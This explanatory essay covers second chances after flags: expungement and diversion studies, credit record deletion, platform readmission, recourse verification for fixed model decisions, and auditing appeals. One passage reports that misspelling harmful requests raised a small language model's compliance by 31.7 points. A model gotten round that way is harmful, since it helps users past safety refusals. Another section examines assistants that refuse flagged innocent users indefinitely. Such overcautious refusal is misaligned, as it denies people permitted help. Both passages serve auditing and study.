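Laws that clear criminal records are a real-world test of letting bad marks expire, and the early results looked very good. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that within a year, people who had a conviction expunged earned over 22% more than their earlier earnings trend had predicted, mostly because people with little or no work found jobs. Very few committed new crimes. But only 6.5% of those eligible got an expungement within five years. People had to apply, and those who did may already have been looking for better jobs and unlikely to reoffend. The study therefore shows that these people were safe to forgive, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from forgiving them.

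California's Proposition 47 allowed courts to reduce some old felonies to misdemeanours. In San Joaquin County, the public defender's office had thousands of felonies reduced without waiting for anyone to ask. For many defendants, the first letter of their surname determined the order (Cato Institute, 2024). Because surnames are unrelated to how ready people are to work, researchers could compare people whose reductions came early with similar people whose reductions came later. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, found better employment among people who had probably requested their reduction, but no benefit in the larger group who hadn't. The researchers also notified a random subset of people about the change, which made no difference to their employment either.

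These people still had a misdemeanour on file. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, looked at laws that can hide a whole record. They linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and a Texas county to tax data, and studied three rules:

- A federal law stops background-check companies from reporting charges that didn't lead to a conviction after seven years, for jobs paying less than $75,000.
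- Maryland applies a similar limit to convictions.
- Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law of 2018 automatically seals charges that didn't lead to a conviction. The researchers compared people whose charges the state sealed with people who missed the first round because they owed fines or fees.

None of the three raised employment on average. The federal rule does seem to hide the records. In data on more than 11 million charges from one large background-check company, no charge that ended without a conviction appeared after seven years. The records had also done harm before they were hidden. Six years after a first misdemeanour charge that ended without a conviction, employment was still 7% to 8% lower than before the charge, although illness, addiction or other troubles may explain part of the fall.

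Agan and colleagues think the early damage lasts. Someone loses a job because of a charge, the gap in their work history keeps them from getting the next one, and by the time the record disappears employers have other reasons to turn them away. Clearing the record removes a bad mark but adds nothing good, unlike the published ratings that helped the new workers in Pallais's hiring experiment. Gig work fits this explanation. Ride-hailing platforms check an applicant's record but ask for little work history, and the share of people doing gig work more than doubled after the seven-year mark, though only from 0.3% to about 0.7%.

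An AI assistant is more like the ride-hailing platform than the ordinary employer. If the flag is all that keeps a user out, the user should regain access as soon as it expires, though that won't bring back a client they lost during the suspension.

The null result for Pennsylvania is less certain than the others, because the state sealed the records between June 2019 and June 2020 and the pandemic disrupted work for everyone. But a study of New Zealand's automatic sealing after seven years also found no effect on employment, and a study of automatic expungement in four states found no statistically significant effects, according to a U.S. Department of Labor review.

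*New Survey Confirms Impact of Clean Slate Policies*, from the Clean Slate Initiative, the campaign group behind many of these laws, gives more positive results: 42% of people with automatically sealed records reported improvements in their work and finances. The survey has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have reported the same without the law. It may still pick up real benefits that tax data miss, such as better family relationships, which 35% reported.

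Over half of the eligible people in the survey's three states didn't know about their state's law. Colleen Chien (2026), in *Paper Prisons’ Digital Juneteenth Pre-Pilot*, argues that people can't act on a freedom they haven't heard about. In her small trial in Santa Clara County, California, 50 people were emailed that their records had been cleared, and 42% replied. The replies show interest, but not whether the email helped anyone get a job, and the notices in San Joaquin County are a reason not to expect too much from better notification alone.

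### Avoiding the mark in the first place

The results are much better when a court never adds the mark. Diversion lets a defendant avoid a conviction, usually by completing a period of supervision. In Texas, a judge can delay finding a defendant guilty while they serve what is in effect probation, then dismiss the case if they complete it. If they break the conditions, the judge can convict them.

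In *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021) studied two sudden changes in the diversion rate in Harris County, Texas. In 1994 a change in the law cut the rate for certain first-time felony defendants by 24 percentage points. In 2007 voters unexpectedly rejected a ballot measure to expand the jail, and the rate for low-risk defendants rose by 18 points. People charged just before and just after each date were otherwise alike, so differences in their later lives probably came from the courts' decisions.

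In both cases, diversion cut the chance of another conviction within ten years by about 45% and the total number of later convictions by about 75%. In the 1994 group, it raised employment by 18 percentage points and total earnings over the ten years by $85,365. The estimated effects on employment and earnings in the 2007 group were also positive but not statistically significant. These estimates apply only to defendants whose treatment depended on the policy change.

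Selection can't easily explain these results, but the lack of a felony record might not be the only cause. The threat of a delayed conviction could also have kept people out of trouble. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel give two reasons to think the record mattered most. The benefits lasted long after supervision ended, and diversion had no similar effect on repeat offenders, who already had a felony record. The groups also spent about the same amount of time in custody, so that doesn't explain the difference.

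How early a second chance comes is probably part of why some work and others fail, but the studies also differ in other ways. Diversion spared people a felony conviction, while most of the record-clearing rules hid lesser marks. Agan and colleagues found no benefit even from sealing charges as little as 18 months old. They cite a similar pattern in medical debt, where cancelling debts more than a year old did not improve people's finances or mental health, but cancelling debts before patients left the hospital led patients to use more health care.

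This is a reason for an operator to put a first-time suspect on probation rather than suspend them and forgive them later. The novelist could keep ordinary access, with a temporary limit on the riskiest requests, and would lose nothing more if the suspicion proved wrong. Roughly half of the diverted defendants completed their supervision, so an operator should expect many people to fail probation.

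### Deleted credit records

Credit bureaus in the United States must drop a bankruptcy from a person's report after ten years, and most other bad marks after seven. Nothing else in the person's life changes that day, so the removal is a good opportunity to measure the mark's effect. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, compared people whose bankruptcies had disappeared from their reports with people whose bankruptcies still appeared.

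Among former bankrupts who already had good scores for that group, the deletion lifted scores past those of another 19% of the population, on average, and raised credit card limits by $1,800. But over the next few years, former bankrupts had lower scores and more late payments than their scores before the deletion had predicted. Either the old bankruptcy still helped predict trouble, or the new credit caused some of it, or both.

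A mark can be useful for some decisions but not others. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that deleting bankruptcy records raised borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a large effect. It also found that, once basic facts about a person are known, a hidden bankruptcy predicts problems with credit but not problems at work. An operator could apply the same test to old flags. A two-year-old flag for spam may still predict spam without predicting whether the user will write malware. If so, it should stop counting towards decisions about malware sooner than towards decisions about spam.

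Deleting one group's bad marks can hurt other people. In 2017 US credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people who lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and that their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had such a record, credit moved away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from neighbours with bad records. Even so, *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that deleting bankruptcies helps former bankrupts substantially and reduces overall welfare only modestly.

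Chile went much further in 2012, when the government made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman compared borrowers who looked safer because of the deletion with those who looked riskier. The first group borrowed 11.8% more, the second borrowed 6.4% less, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The second group included many poorer people who had never defaulted but could no longer prove it. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman warns that such policies often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

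Employers can behave like Chile's lenders when they can't see applicants' records. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications in New Jersey and New York City, before and after new laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterward. Without the records, employers seem to have guessed from race instead, which hurt Black applicants who had no record.

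A misuse detector could make the same substitution. If the operator deletes old violations and retrains the model, the model may put more weight on a user's country, dialect or account type, and flag people who have never broken a rule. This risk is greatest if the operator hides everyone's past at once, and smaller if penalties end on a fixed date while clean records stay visible.

### Readmission on online platforms

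YouTube uses several of these rules together. A strike against a channel expires after 90 days, but YouTube can terminate a channel that gets three strikes within that time. For years, termination meant a lifetime ban. In October 2025, YouTube began a pilot that lets some creators apply for a new channel one year after losing the old one. YouTube considers how severe or persistent their violations were, and whether they might still harm other users. People removed for copyright infringement can't apply.

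YouTube's programme combines a fixed one-year wait with a judgement about the person. Successful applicants start again without their old subscribers, but they can re-upload old videos that meet the current rules. Creators YouTube banned by mistake must also wait the year, unless they win an appeal first.

Platforms' own figures on second chances need the same care as the early studies of expungement. YouTube said in 2019 that 94% of creators who received a first strike never received a second. This is good evidence that most people with one strike are safe to keep. It doesn't show that the strike changed their behaviour, because many may have broken a rule by accident and would not have done so again anyway. Figures from the new programme would have a similar problem, since YouTube picks the applicants it expects to follow the rules.

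A platform could solve this by copying San Joaquin County. It could sort eligible people by the first letter of their username, readmit half of them after six months and the other half after 12, and compare how many in each half broke the rules in their first months back. If the two rates were the same, the extra six months would only have kept people out for longer.

The platform would also have to tell people when they can return. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that underrates an applicant and later corrects its ranking. Nothing changes, because the applicant has gone elsewhere and can't see the correction. In the paper's model, the firm gets the applicant back by leaving the job vacant for a round, which everyone can see. A user whose flag has lapsed without notice is in the applicant's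 position, and a short email with the date would be enough to bring them back.

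## How can an auditor test whether a decision can change at all?

A flagged user can explain themselves, send documents or wait, but some decisions stay the same whatever the user does. An auditor can look for these fixed predictions before anyone appeals by changing a copy of a user's record and running the model on each changed version.

### Checking every possible change

Kothari and colleagues call this recourse verification. For each person, the auditor takes four steps:

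1. List the changes the person could make and the rules those changes must obey. People can get older but not younger, for example, and two more years of account history also add two years to their age.
2. Apply every permitted combination of changes to the person's record. The resulting profiles, plus the current one, are the reachable set.
3. Run the model on each profile in the set.
4. Answer yes if any profile gets the desired decision. Answer no if none does and the set is complete. If none does but the set is incomplete, the answer is undecided.

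The auditor only needs to be able to run the model, not to know how it works. They can also reuse the reachable sets to check each new version of the model.

In Kothari and colleagues' example, a lender knows whether each applicant has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Either answer can change from no to yes, but not back.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Would default | Would repay | Most accurate decision |
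|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Reject |

The most accurate model rejects all 42 people over 60 who have applied before, because more of them would default than repay. They can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so their reachable set contains only their current profile and their predictions are fixed, including those for the 15 who would have repaid. A lender that checked only accuracy would prefer this model to one that approved everyone, because the latter would make 12 more mistakes.

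Sometimes the auditor can prove that a person has recourse without running the model on their reachable set. For example, the reachable set of a first-time applicant over 60 covers the second and fourth rows, which contain 40 of the 90 people who would repay. Any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 40 of those 90 must approve at least one of the two profiles. The same guarantee for people in the fourth row requires a model that wrongly rejects fewer than 15, and it doesn't apply here because this model wrongly rejects exactly 15.

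### Why ordinary recourse tools miss fixed predictions

Most tools that advise rejected applicants can't prove that no useful advice exists. Some search only the records of real people, so they can miss a change that would work. Others ignore the rules that link features and may recommend an impossible change, such as lengthening an account history without getting older.

Kothari and colleagues tested two such tools on lending data. In one test, a home-equity credit model gave fixed predictions to 22.3% of the people it rejected. One of the tools, DiCE, proposed impossible changes for 42.1% of the people rejected and found no changes for another 42.7%, although about half of this second group had a way to get approved. When DiCE found none, it displayed an error message with a suggestion to try different settings, so a lender couldn't tell whether the prediction was fixed or the search had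 failed.

Leaving out the more complicated rules can hide the problem almost entirely. With a simpler model, 22.2% of rejected applicants had predictions they couldn't change. When the researchers enforced only basic rules, such as which features can't decrease, about 99% seemed able to change theirs.

Lenders can sometimes reduce the number of fixed predictions with almost no loss in performance. Two of the home-equity models ranked applicants about equally well, but one gave fixed predictions to 31.3% of the people it rejected and the other to 22.3%.

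### From individuals to whole groups

An auditor who checks only the people in a data set can miss problems that affect future applicants. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore test whole regions of possible profiles, such as every man aged 21 to 25. A region is confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and responsive if everyone in it has recourse, though many regions are neither.

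The software ReVer searches for the largest confined region it can describe with an upper and lower limit on each feature. It relies on a way of proving that a set of conditions can't all be true. Suppose approval requires a score s of at least 5, but nobody in the region can get above 3. These conditions can be written as −s ≤ −5 and s ≤ 3. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so nobody in the region can be approved. ReVer looks for a region and a proof of this kind at the same time. The proof covers everyone who fits the region's description, whether or not they appear in the data.

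Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with simpler checks on 155 groups of home-equity applicants. When they checked only the people in the training data, 91.6% of the groups appeared responsive, but 37.4% of all the groups were wrongly labeled that way. Checking 100 random profiles per group reduced this error to 12.3%. Many of the missed profiles were probably rare, because in a separate sample of applicants, only 1.9% of groups contained someone with a fixed prediction that the first check had missed. A lender with millions of applicants would encounter more of them.

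ReVer can also audit a model without any personal data. Lawless and colleagues used it on a points system that Pennsylvania developed to help judges assess the risk of reoffending, in which a score under 5 means low risk. They let everything in the criminal record change but kept age and gender fixed. ReVer found two groups, one of them men aged 21 to 25, that could never get a low-risk rating, even with the best possible record.

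The method works only for models that add up weighted features, as a points system does. A misuse detector is likely to be more complicated. The list of confined regions can also be too long to be useful. In each of three data sets with fewer than 50 features, ReVer found at least 100 confined regions.

### Sampling when there are too many changes to list

Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million possible profiles, and an assistant's users can word a message in endless ways. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, test a random sample of feasible changes instead of all of them. They define the responsiveness of a decision as

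ρ(x) = the probability that f(x + a + ε) is the desired decision

where x is the person's record, f is the model, a is a random feasible change, and ε is any side effect of that change. For example, someone who posts more often will probably also post more links.

The auditor picks a threshold τ and tests whether responsiveness is below it. If responsiveness were exactly τ, the chance that n independent samples would all fail is (1 − τ)ⁿ. To keep the risk of wrongly calling a decision unresponsive below α, the auditor needs

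n > log α / log(1 − τ)

With a 1% threshold and a 5% error rate, the auditor needs at least 299 samples with no success. If one sample succeeds, the auditor needs at least 473 in total.

| Threshold | Samples needed if none succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cheon and colleagues checked the test on a German credit data set small enough for them to calculate the true answers. With 30 samples per person and a 10% threshold, the test caught 88% of the unresponsive decisions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others.

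A single success proves that a decision can change, but 299 failures don't prove that it can't. If one in 200 feasible changes works, 299 random samples will all fail 22% of the time. The auditor also picks changes at random, while a well-informed person would choose one that works. Even a decision with low responsiveness can therefore leave people a good way to change it, as long as the operator tells them what to do.

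### Defendants who can't change their prediction

Cheon and colleagues used the test on models that predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Their data covered 29,400 people in New York State. They allowed each person's criminal history to shrink to nothing and participation in education and treatment programmes to increase. They kept age, sex, time served, and any history of drug or alcohol abuse the same.

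The paper reports that 17.3% of the people predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions, meaning that responsiveness was below the 1% threshold. The true share may be higher, because the 5,084 people reported to have fixed predictions make up 17.3% of everyone in the data, including people predicted not to reoffend.

To find the cause, the researchers relaxed one rule at a time and measured how much responsiveness rose. It rose most when they treated age at release or record of drug abuse as something people could change. The model relied so heavily on these two features that a clean criminal history could not outweigh them. Cheon and colleagues think removing both would largely solve the problem, although a model without them might predict less accurately.

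Ordinary audits can miss this kind of failure. According to Cheon and colleagues, Pennsylvania's points system predicted that every man under 21 would reoffend, whatever his criminal history. Outside experts audited the system regularly and did not notice.

### Applying the test to the assistant

The same test can be used on language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. Cheon and colleagues tested four small models on harmful requests, treating each rewording as a feasible change. OLMo 2 7B looked safest at first, complying with 22.7% of the requests, but misspelling words in the requests raised this by 31.7 percentage points. The study looked for refusals that change too easily, but an auditor could use the same procedure to find refusals that never change.

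What follows is a proposed application, which Cheon and colleagues have not tested. Suppose a detector has flagged the novelist who asks about poisons, and the assistant now refuses their questions. The auditor could sample from four kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Options | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | None, or an explanation of the scene | The explanation must be true |
| Document | None, a publisher's confirmation, or the chapter | The chapter will take 30 days to write |
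| Waiting period | None, 30 days or 90 days | Nothing else on the record changes |
| Conversation | Continue the old one or start a fresh one | A fresh one leaves out earlier messages |

These options allow 32 combinations, including doing nothing. The auditor could list them all, but would still have to sample different wordings of the explanation and repeat the tests to allow for random variation in the answers. The test would work like this:

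1. Make a test copy of the system, so that hundreds of questions about poisons don't end up on the novelist's record. The auditor can set its clock forward to simulate waiting.
2. Pick one of the permitted combinations at random and have a language model write the messages.
3. Ask the original question again.
4. Count a success if the assistant gives the novelist as much help as it would give an unflagged user.
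5. Repeat until there are 299 samples.

Simulated messages can be reasonably realistic. When Zheng and colleagues had a language model write users' replies to unhelpful answers, most raters found 82% of the replies natural. An auditor can also compare fresh conversations with their results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 46% of the information an innocent user needed when the user explained their purpose at the start, and 50% when the explanation came later. If starting again with an explanation helps unflagged users but not the novelist, the flag on the novelist's account is probably the reason.

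If all 299 samples fail, the auditor can call the refusal unresponsive at the 1% threshold. If some succeed, the auditor should look at what they have in common. Perhaps every success included a publisher's confirmation. A novelist without a publisher can't get one, so the auditor should remove that option and run the test again.

Testing all 2,880 flagged users this way would take 861,120 samples. Testing a random 100 of them would take 29,900, which is manageable if software makes the decision. If staff have to read the documents, the auditor could instead use the 10% threshold and test 29 samples per person. Some mistakes are likely when the auditor tests many people. If 100 users each had a responsiveness of exactly 1%, the 299-sample test would wrongly call about five of them unresponsive.

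### Who decides what is feasible?

The result depends on which changes the auditor allows. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) proves that, for the models it studies, everyone has recourse if features have no limits and people can change at least one of them. An auditor who set no limit on income could therefore pass a model even if real applicants had no achievable way to change its decisions. A company that audits itself has a reason to set loose limits, because they make its model more likely to pass. Limits that are too tight can make recourse look impossible when it isn't.

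Kothari and colleagues recommend using only rules that nobody could dispute, such as the rule that people don't get younger. A real person faces these limits and others, so if no change works under the general rules, none will work for that person. If a change does work under the general rules, that person may still be unable to make it. An audit of this kind can therefore show that a model gives some people no way to change its decision, but not that the model is safe. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that relying on general rules can make an obstacle in someone's circumstances look like a personal failing.

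When experts disagree about the rules, the auditor can repeat the test under each version. Cheon and colleagues did this with a British score for allocating liver transplants. They tested whether the score's estimate of how long a patient would survive without a transplant rose if the patient got cancer. For patients aged 40 to 59, the estimate rose in about 10% of cases under one set of assumptions about cancer's other effects, and in over 50% under two others. These figures are rough because the test used 30 samples per patient, while the researchers' own formula requires 299 for the 1% threshold they chose.

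### Changes that people can't afford

A decision may be changeable in principle but require more effort than the person can manage. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by how far a person has to move relative to everyone else. With a limit of ten percentile points, for example, someone could move up five points in income and down five in debt. The researchers tested standard models that combine many decision trees, using six data sets and limits of 10 and 20 points. A search found a change within the limit for between 9% and 73% of the people the models rejected.

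Developers can train a model so that more of the people it rejects could get approved by making a change within a set budget. CERBO lets them choose a target share and adjusts the training until the model reaches it. On one lending data set with the ten-point budget, a standard model was 72.8% accurate, and 9% of the people it rejected could get approved this way. A CERBO model was 71.9% accurate, and 91% could. But CERBO checks only that the model would approve people after the change, not that they would be more likely to repay.

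*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) notes that people in disadvantaged groups often have to do more to turn a credit rejection into an approval. It also finds that giving some training examples more weight, a common way to make a model's decisions fairer, widens this gap. An auditor should therefore compare how much people in each group must do to change a decision, even if the groups have similar approval rates.

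### When an easy change is a weakness

An auditor of a misuse detector also has to look for decisions that change too easily. Cheon and colleagues trained 901 models to detect bots on Twitter and counted a flag as vulnerable if at least 5% of feasible changes would remove it. The table compares the models that different selection rules would choose.

| How the researchers chose the model | Flags vulnerable to gaming | AUC |
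|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, ignoring gaming | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Only features that users can't change | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Approximate check for gaming | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Exact check for gaming | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Using only features that users can't change prevented gaming but left the model not much better than guessing. The exact check reduced accuracy far less. The approximate check was dangerous because it identified none of the chosen model's flags as vulnerable, when more than half were.

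These figures don't separate honest people from dishonest ones. A change that lets a bot escape may also be the only way for a real person to clear their name. To test the assistant for this, the auditor could run the samples twice, once with a real novelist's explanations and documents and once with the best imitations a scammer could produce. Suppose 40% of the honest attempts succeed and 8% of the fake ones do. If innocent users and misusers are equally likely to try, that ratio of five to one is above the minimum of about 4.1 from the earlier example. If 10% of the fakes succeeded, the ratio would be four to one, which is too low.

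## How can an auditor tell whether appeals work in practice?

Even if a decision can be changed, the person it affects may never get it changed. The usual measure of an appeals process is its reversal rate, which counts only people who appeal. That rate can look good while most wrongly restricted people stay restricted.

Suppose an operator has wrongly restricted 10,000 people. Of these, 60% notice the restriction, 15% of those who notice appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed.

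| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Wrongly restricted | 10,000 |
| Notice the restriction | 6,000 |
| Appeal | 900 |
| Get the decision reversed | 540 |

The operator can report a success rate of 60%, but 9,460 people are still restricted.

The reversal rate can also rise while the process gets worse. Suppose the operator starts asking for two more documents with each appeal. Only 5% of those who notice the restriction now appeal, but they have the strongest cases and 80% of them win. The reversal rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the number of people restored falls from 540 to 240. A low rate could mean either that most people who appeal are guilty or that the reviewers reject almost everyone.

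### Five things to measure

An auditor therefore has to follow people from the restriction to the point where they get back what they lost.

| Stage | What to measure | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of restricted people who know about the restriction, the reason and the appeal | Survey a random sample of restricted users |
| Take-up | Share of those people who appeal | Match appeals to restrictions, and ask the others why they didn't appeal |
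| Time | Days until a decision, including the slowest tenth of cases | Compare the wait with the length of the restriction |
| Reversal | Share of appeals that succeed, for each type of restriction | Record whether the reviewer saw the evidence |
| Restoration | Share of successful appellants who get back their access, data and income | Compare the list of successful appeals with the current state of the accounts |

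The last check would have exposed a failure at the chat service Discord. Starting in May 2026, Discord banned thousands of people for posting harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards. One user said Discord had flagged a screenshot from the game Minecraft as child sexual abuse material (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord's software compares pictures with known harmful material, and its staff are supposed to review every match.

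Discord said in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* that the system should only have paused a user's uploads during the review. A bug made it ban the account instead, and then kept the ban from ending automatically. GMX reports that bans stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

The bug affected about 8,200 accounts before another 200 bans in a single weekend alerted Discord to it. Discord could have found it in May by checking how many of the accounts its staff had cleared were still banned. The company says it has now unbanned everyone, but Windows Central reports that users disputed this in a note on X.

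An auditor can easily misjudge how long appeals take, because the fastest cases are often the least typical. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, its coding app. Millions of people saw the post, and a Google DeepMind employee replied to another developer, promising to fix the problem. Google restored the account within a day. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" by systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said it had nothing to do with AI use. Google also promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message.

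Sharma observes that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form. An auditor should report separately on cases resolved through an employee or a viral post, and give the waiting time for everyone else.

A second developer's complaint that weekend shows why restoration has to cover more than the original account. Ed Andersen said Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze then stopped his advertising income and removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. An auditor who checked only the payments account could record a full restoration even though the other two problems remained.

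A quick reversal can still come too late for some people. Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, on 17 October 2026, in the middle of its national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators couldn't get in for several hours. Most appeals take much longer, but the coalition still couldn't reach its audience there at the busiest time of the day.

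### What successful appeals prove

Appeals come from an unrepresentative group of people, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how many decisions are wrong, but can use them to prove a minimum number of mistakes. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) develop this idea for posts that a platform removes automatically. All three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, with no data from any platform.

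When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong. The number of such reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, whoever chooses to appeal. If few people appeal, the minimum is low, but it is still true. Some reversals may not be real concessions, for example because the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture. The minimum is then

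F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

where F is the number of wrongful removals, R is the number of reversals, and ε is the share of reversals that don't reflect a mistake.

In the paper's illustration, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes one million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. The promise allowed for only 30,000 mistakes, so to defend its record, the platform would have to argue that at least 17,000 of the removals it reversed, or 36.2%, had been correct in the first place.

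The auditor can tell that the platform has broken its promise before all the appeals have arrived. The platform breaks its promise at the 30,001st genuine reversal, which comes after about 64% of the eventual total. If it were heading for 150,000 reversals, the auditor would know after 20% of them.

The calculation is valid only if every reversal concerns one of the million removals and the reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence. If a novelist wins an appeal by sending in a new chapter, that reversal doesn't count, because the platform may have judged the original record correctly. "Wrong" means wrong by the platform's own rules, so a removal that follows a bad rule counts as correct.

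Passing this test does not prove that a platform makes few wrongful removals. If the platform had reversed only 20,000 removals, its rate would be 2%, below the 3% target, but it might still have wrongly removed 200,000 posts whose owners never appealed. It could also pass by rejecting more appeals. And if it let people appeal only 2% of its removals, it could never fail. Agarwal and colleagues would report this last case as uninformative so that nobody mistakes it for a good result.

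Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If those reversals were genuine and concerned bans from the same period, at least 0.37% of its bans were wrong. This minimum reveals little about the actual error rate because so few banned users appealed. Even if Anthropic had granted every appeal, the minimum would have been only about 3.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that comparing the reversals with the platform's own quality checks can reveal a faulty audit or faulty records, but not poor moderation. Suppose the platform has experts check a sample of the million removals, and they estimate that at most 6% were wrong. That allows for 60,000 mistakes, more than the 47,000 reversals, so there is no contradiction. If the error rate then doubled and the experts measured this correctly, their limit would rise to 120,000 and the reversals to perhaps 94,000, so there would still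 be no contradiction.

The test also needs an accuracy target set in advance, which EU law doesn't require. Platforms must report how accurate their automated moderation was, but they can choose how to define accuracy. If a platform defines it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, it can raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

### Testing a random sample

To learn about people who never appeal, an auditor needs a random sample of everyone the operator refused. The auditor can use the same supervised releases that help a system learn, but to measure errors.

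Suppose the operator has refused 10,000 requests. The auditor picks 200 at random, the operator grants them under supervision, and 120 prove harmless. The estimated share of wrongful refusals is 60%, with a 95% interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

or roughly 53% to 67%. The operator has therefore wrongly refused somewhere between 5,300 and 6,700 requests.

This sample can also show that few of the operator's refusals were wrong, which counting reversals can't do. If only two of the 200 requests had proved harmless, the auditor could be fairly confident that fewer than 4% of the refusals were wrong.

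The sample also lets an auditor estimate the share of wrongful refusals that appeals correct, which the reversal rate doesn't show. Suppose appeals have led the operator to reverse 324 of the 10,000 refusals. If about 6,000 of those refusals were wrongful, appeals have corrected about 5% of the mistakes. An operator that published this percentage alongside its reversal rate would give outsiders a much better idea of whether its appeals work.

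An overall sample gives only imprecise estimates for small groups. If ten of the 200 requests came from speakers of a minority language and six of those were harmless, the estimate for that group would also be 60%, but the interval would run from about 26% to 88%. The auditor would have to draw a separate, larger sample from that group.

Users may behave unusually well under supervision, and the operator can't grant dangerous requests at all. For dangerous requests, the auditor must ask new reviewers to judge a random sample of the records instead. US agencies have done this for years. Agarwal and colleagues mention a Department of Labor programme that checks denied claims and has kept records since 2001, and quality reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits.

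The veterans' board shows the weakness of checking records. It selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions at random for a quality review. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, compared those decisions with the results of veterans' further appeals and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often decisions came back to the board. The reviewers may have been looking for different mistakes from the ones that mattered in those appeals. An auditor who re-reads records should use at least some reviewers from outside the organisation.

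### Testing with paired accounts

An auditor can also create accounts and appeal on their behalf. The auditor sets them up in pairs that behave identically except in one respect, such as the language of the appeal. Agan and Starr used the same idea in their fictitious job applications. Because the auditor controls everything the accounts do, the auditor knows which ones broke the rules.

An auditor could get 100 pairs of innocent accounts restricted, then appeal in English for one account in each pair and in Romanian for the other.

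| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both appeals succeed | 60 |
| Neither succeeds | 25 |
| Only the English appeal succeeds | 12 |
| Only the Romanian appeal succeeds | 3 |

Only the last 15 pairs are evidence about the effect of language. If language made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonably strong evidence that appeals in Romanian do worse.

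The auditor should include accounts that have broken a rule harmlessly, for example by spamming other test accounts. If reviewers restored 90% of the innocent accounts and 85% of the guilty ones, the appeals' high success rate would be a sign that reviewers were barely reading them.

Test accounts are new and have no friends or customers, so they can't show how a platform treats someone who has been a member for 20 years. Platforms also try to detect fake accounts, and many forbid them, so the auditor will usually need the company's permission. If the company is involved, the staff who judge the appeals must not know which accounts are part of the test.

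### Appeals in the European Union

The largest body of evidence on appeals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

Almost 50 million reversals suggest that platforms made a huge number of mistakes, although some reversals may have followed new evidence. The total combines many companies and kinds of decision, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether any one company met a reasonable standard. The Commission's announcement also doesn't include the number of decisions that users could have appealed but didn't.

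Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies that give non-binding rulings under the Act, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes more than 10,200 decisions, which took an average of 65 days each.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |
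| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all the decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw what the dispute was about. A default decision shows that the platform didn't cooperate, not whether its original decision was right.

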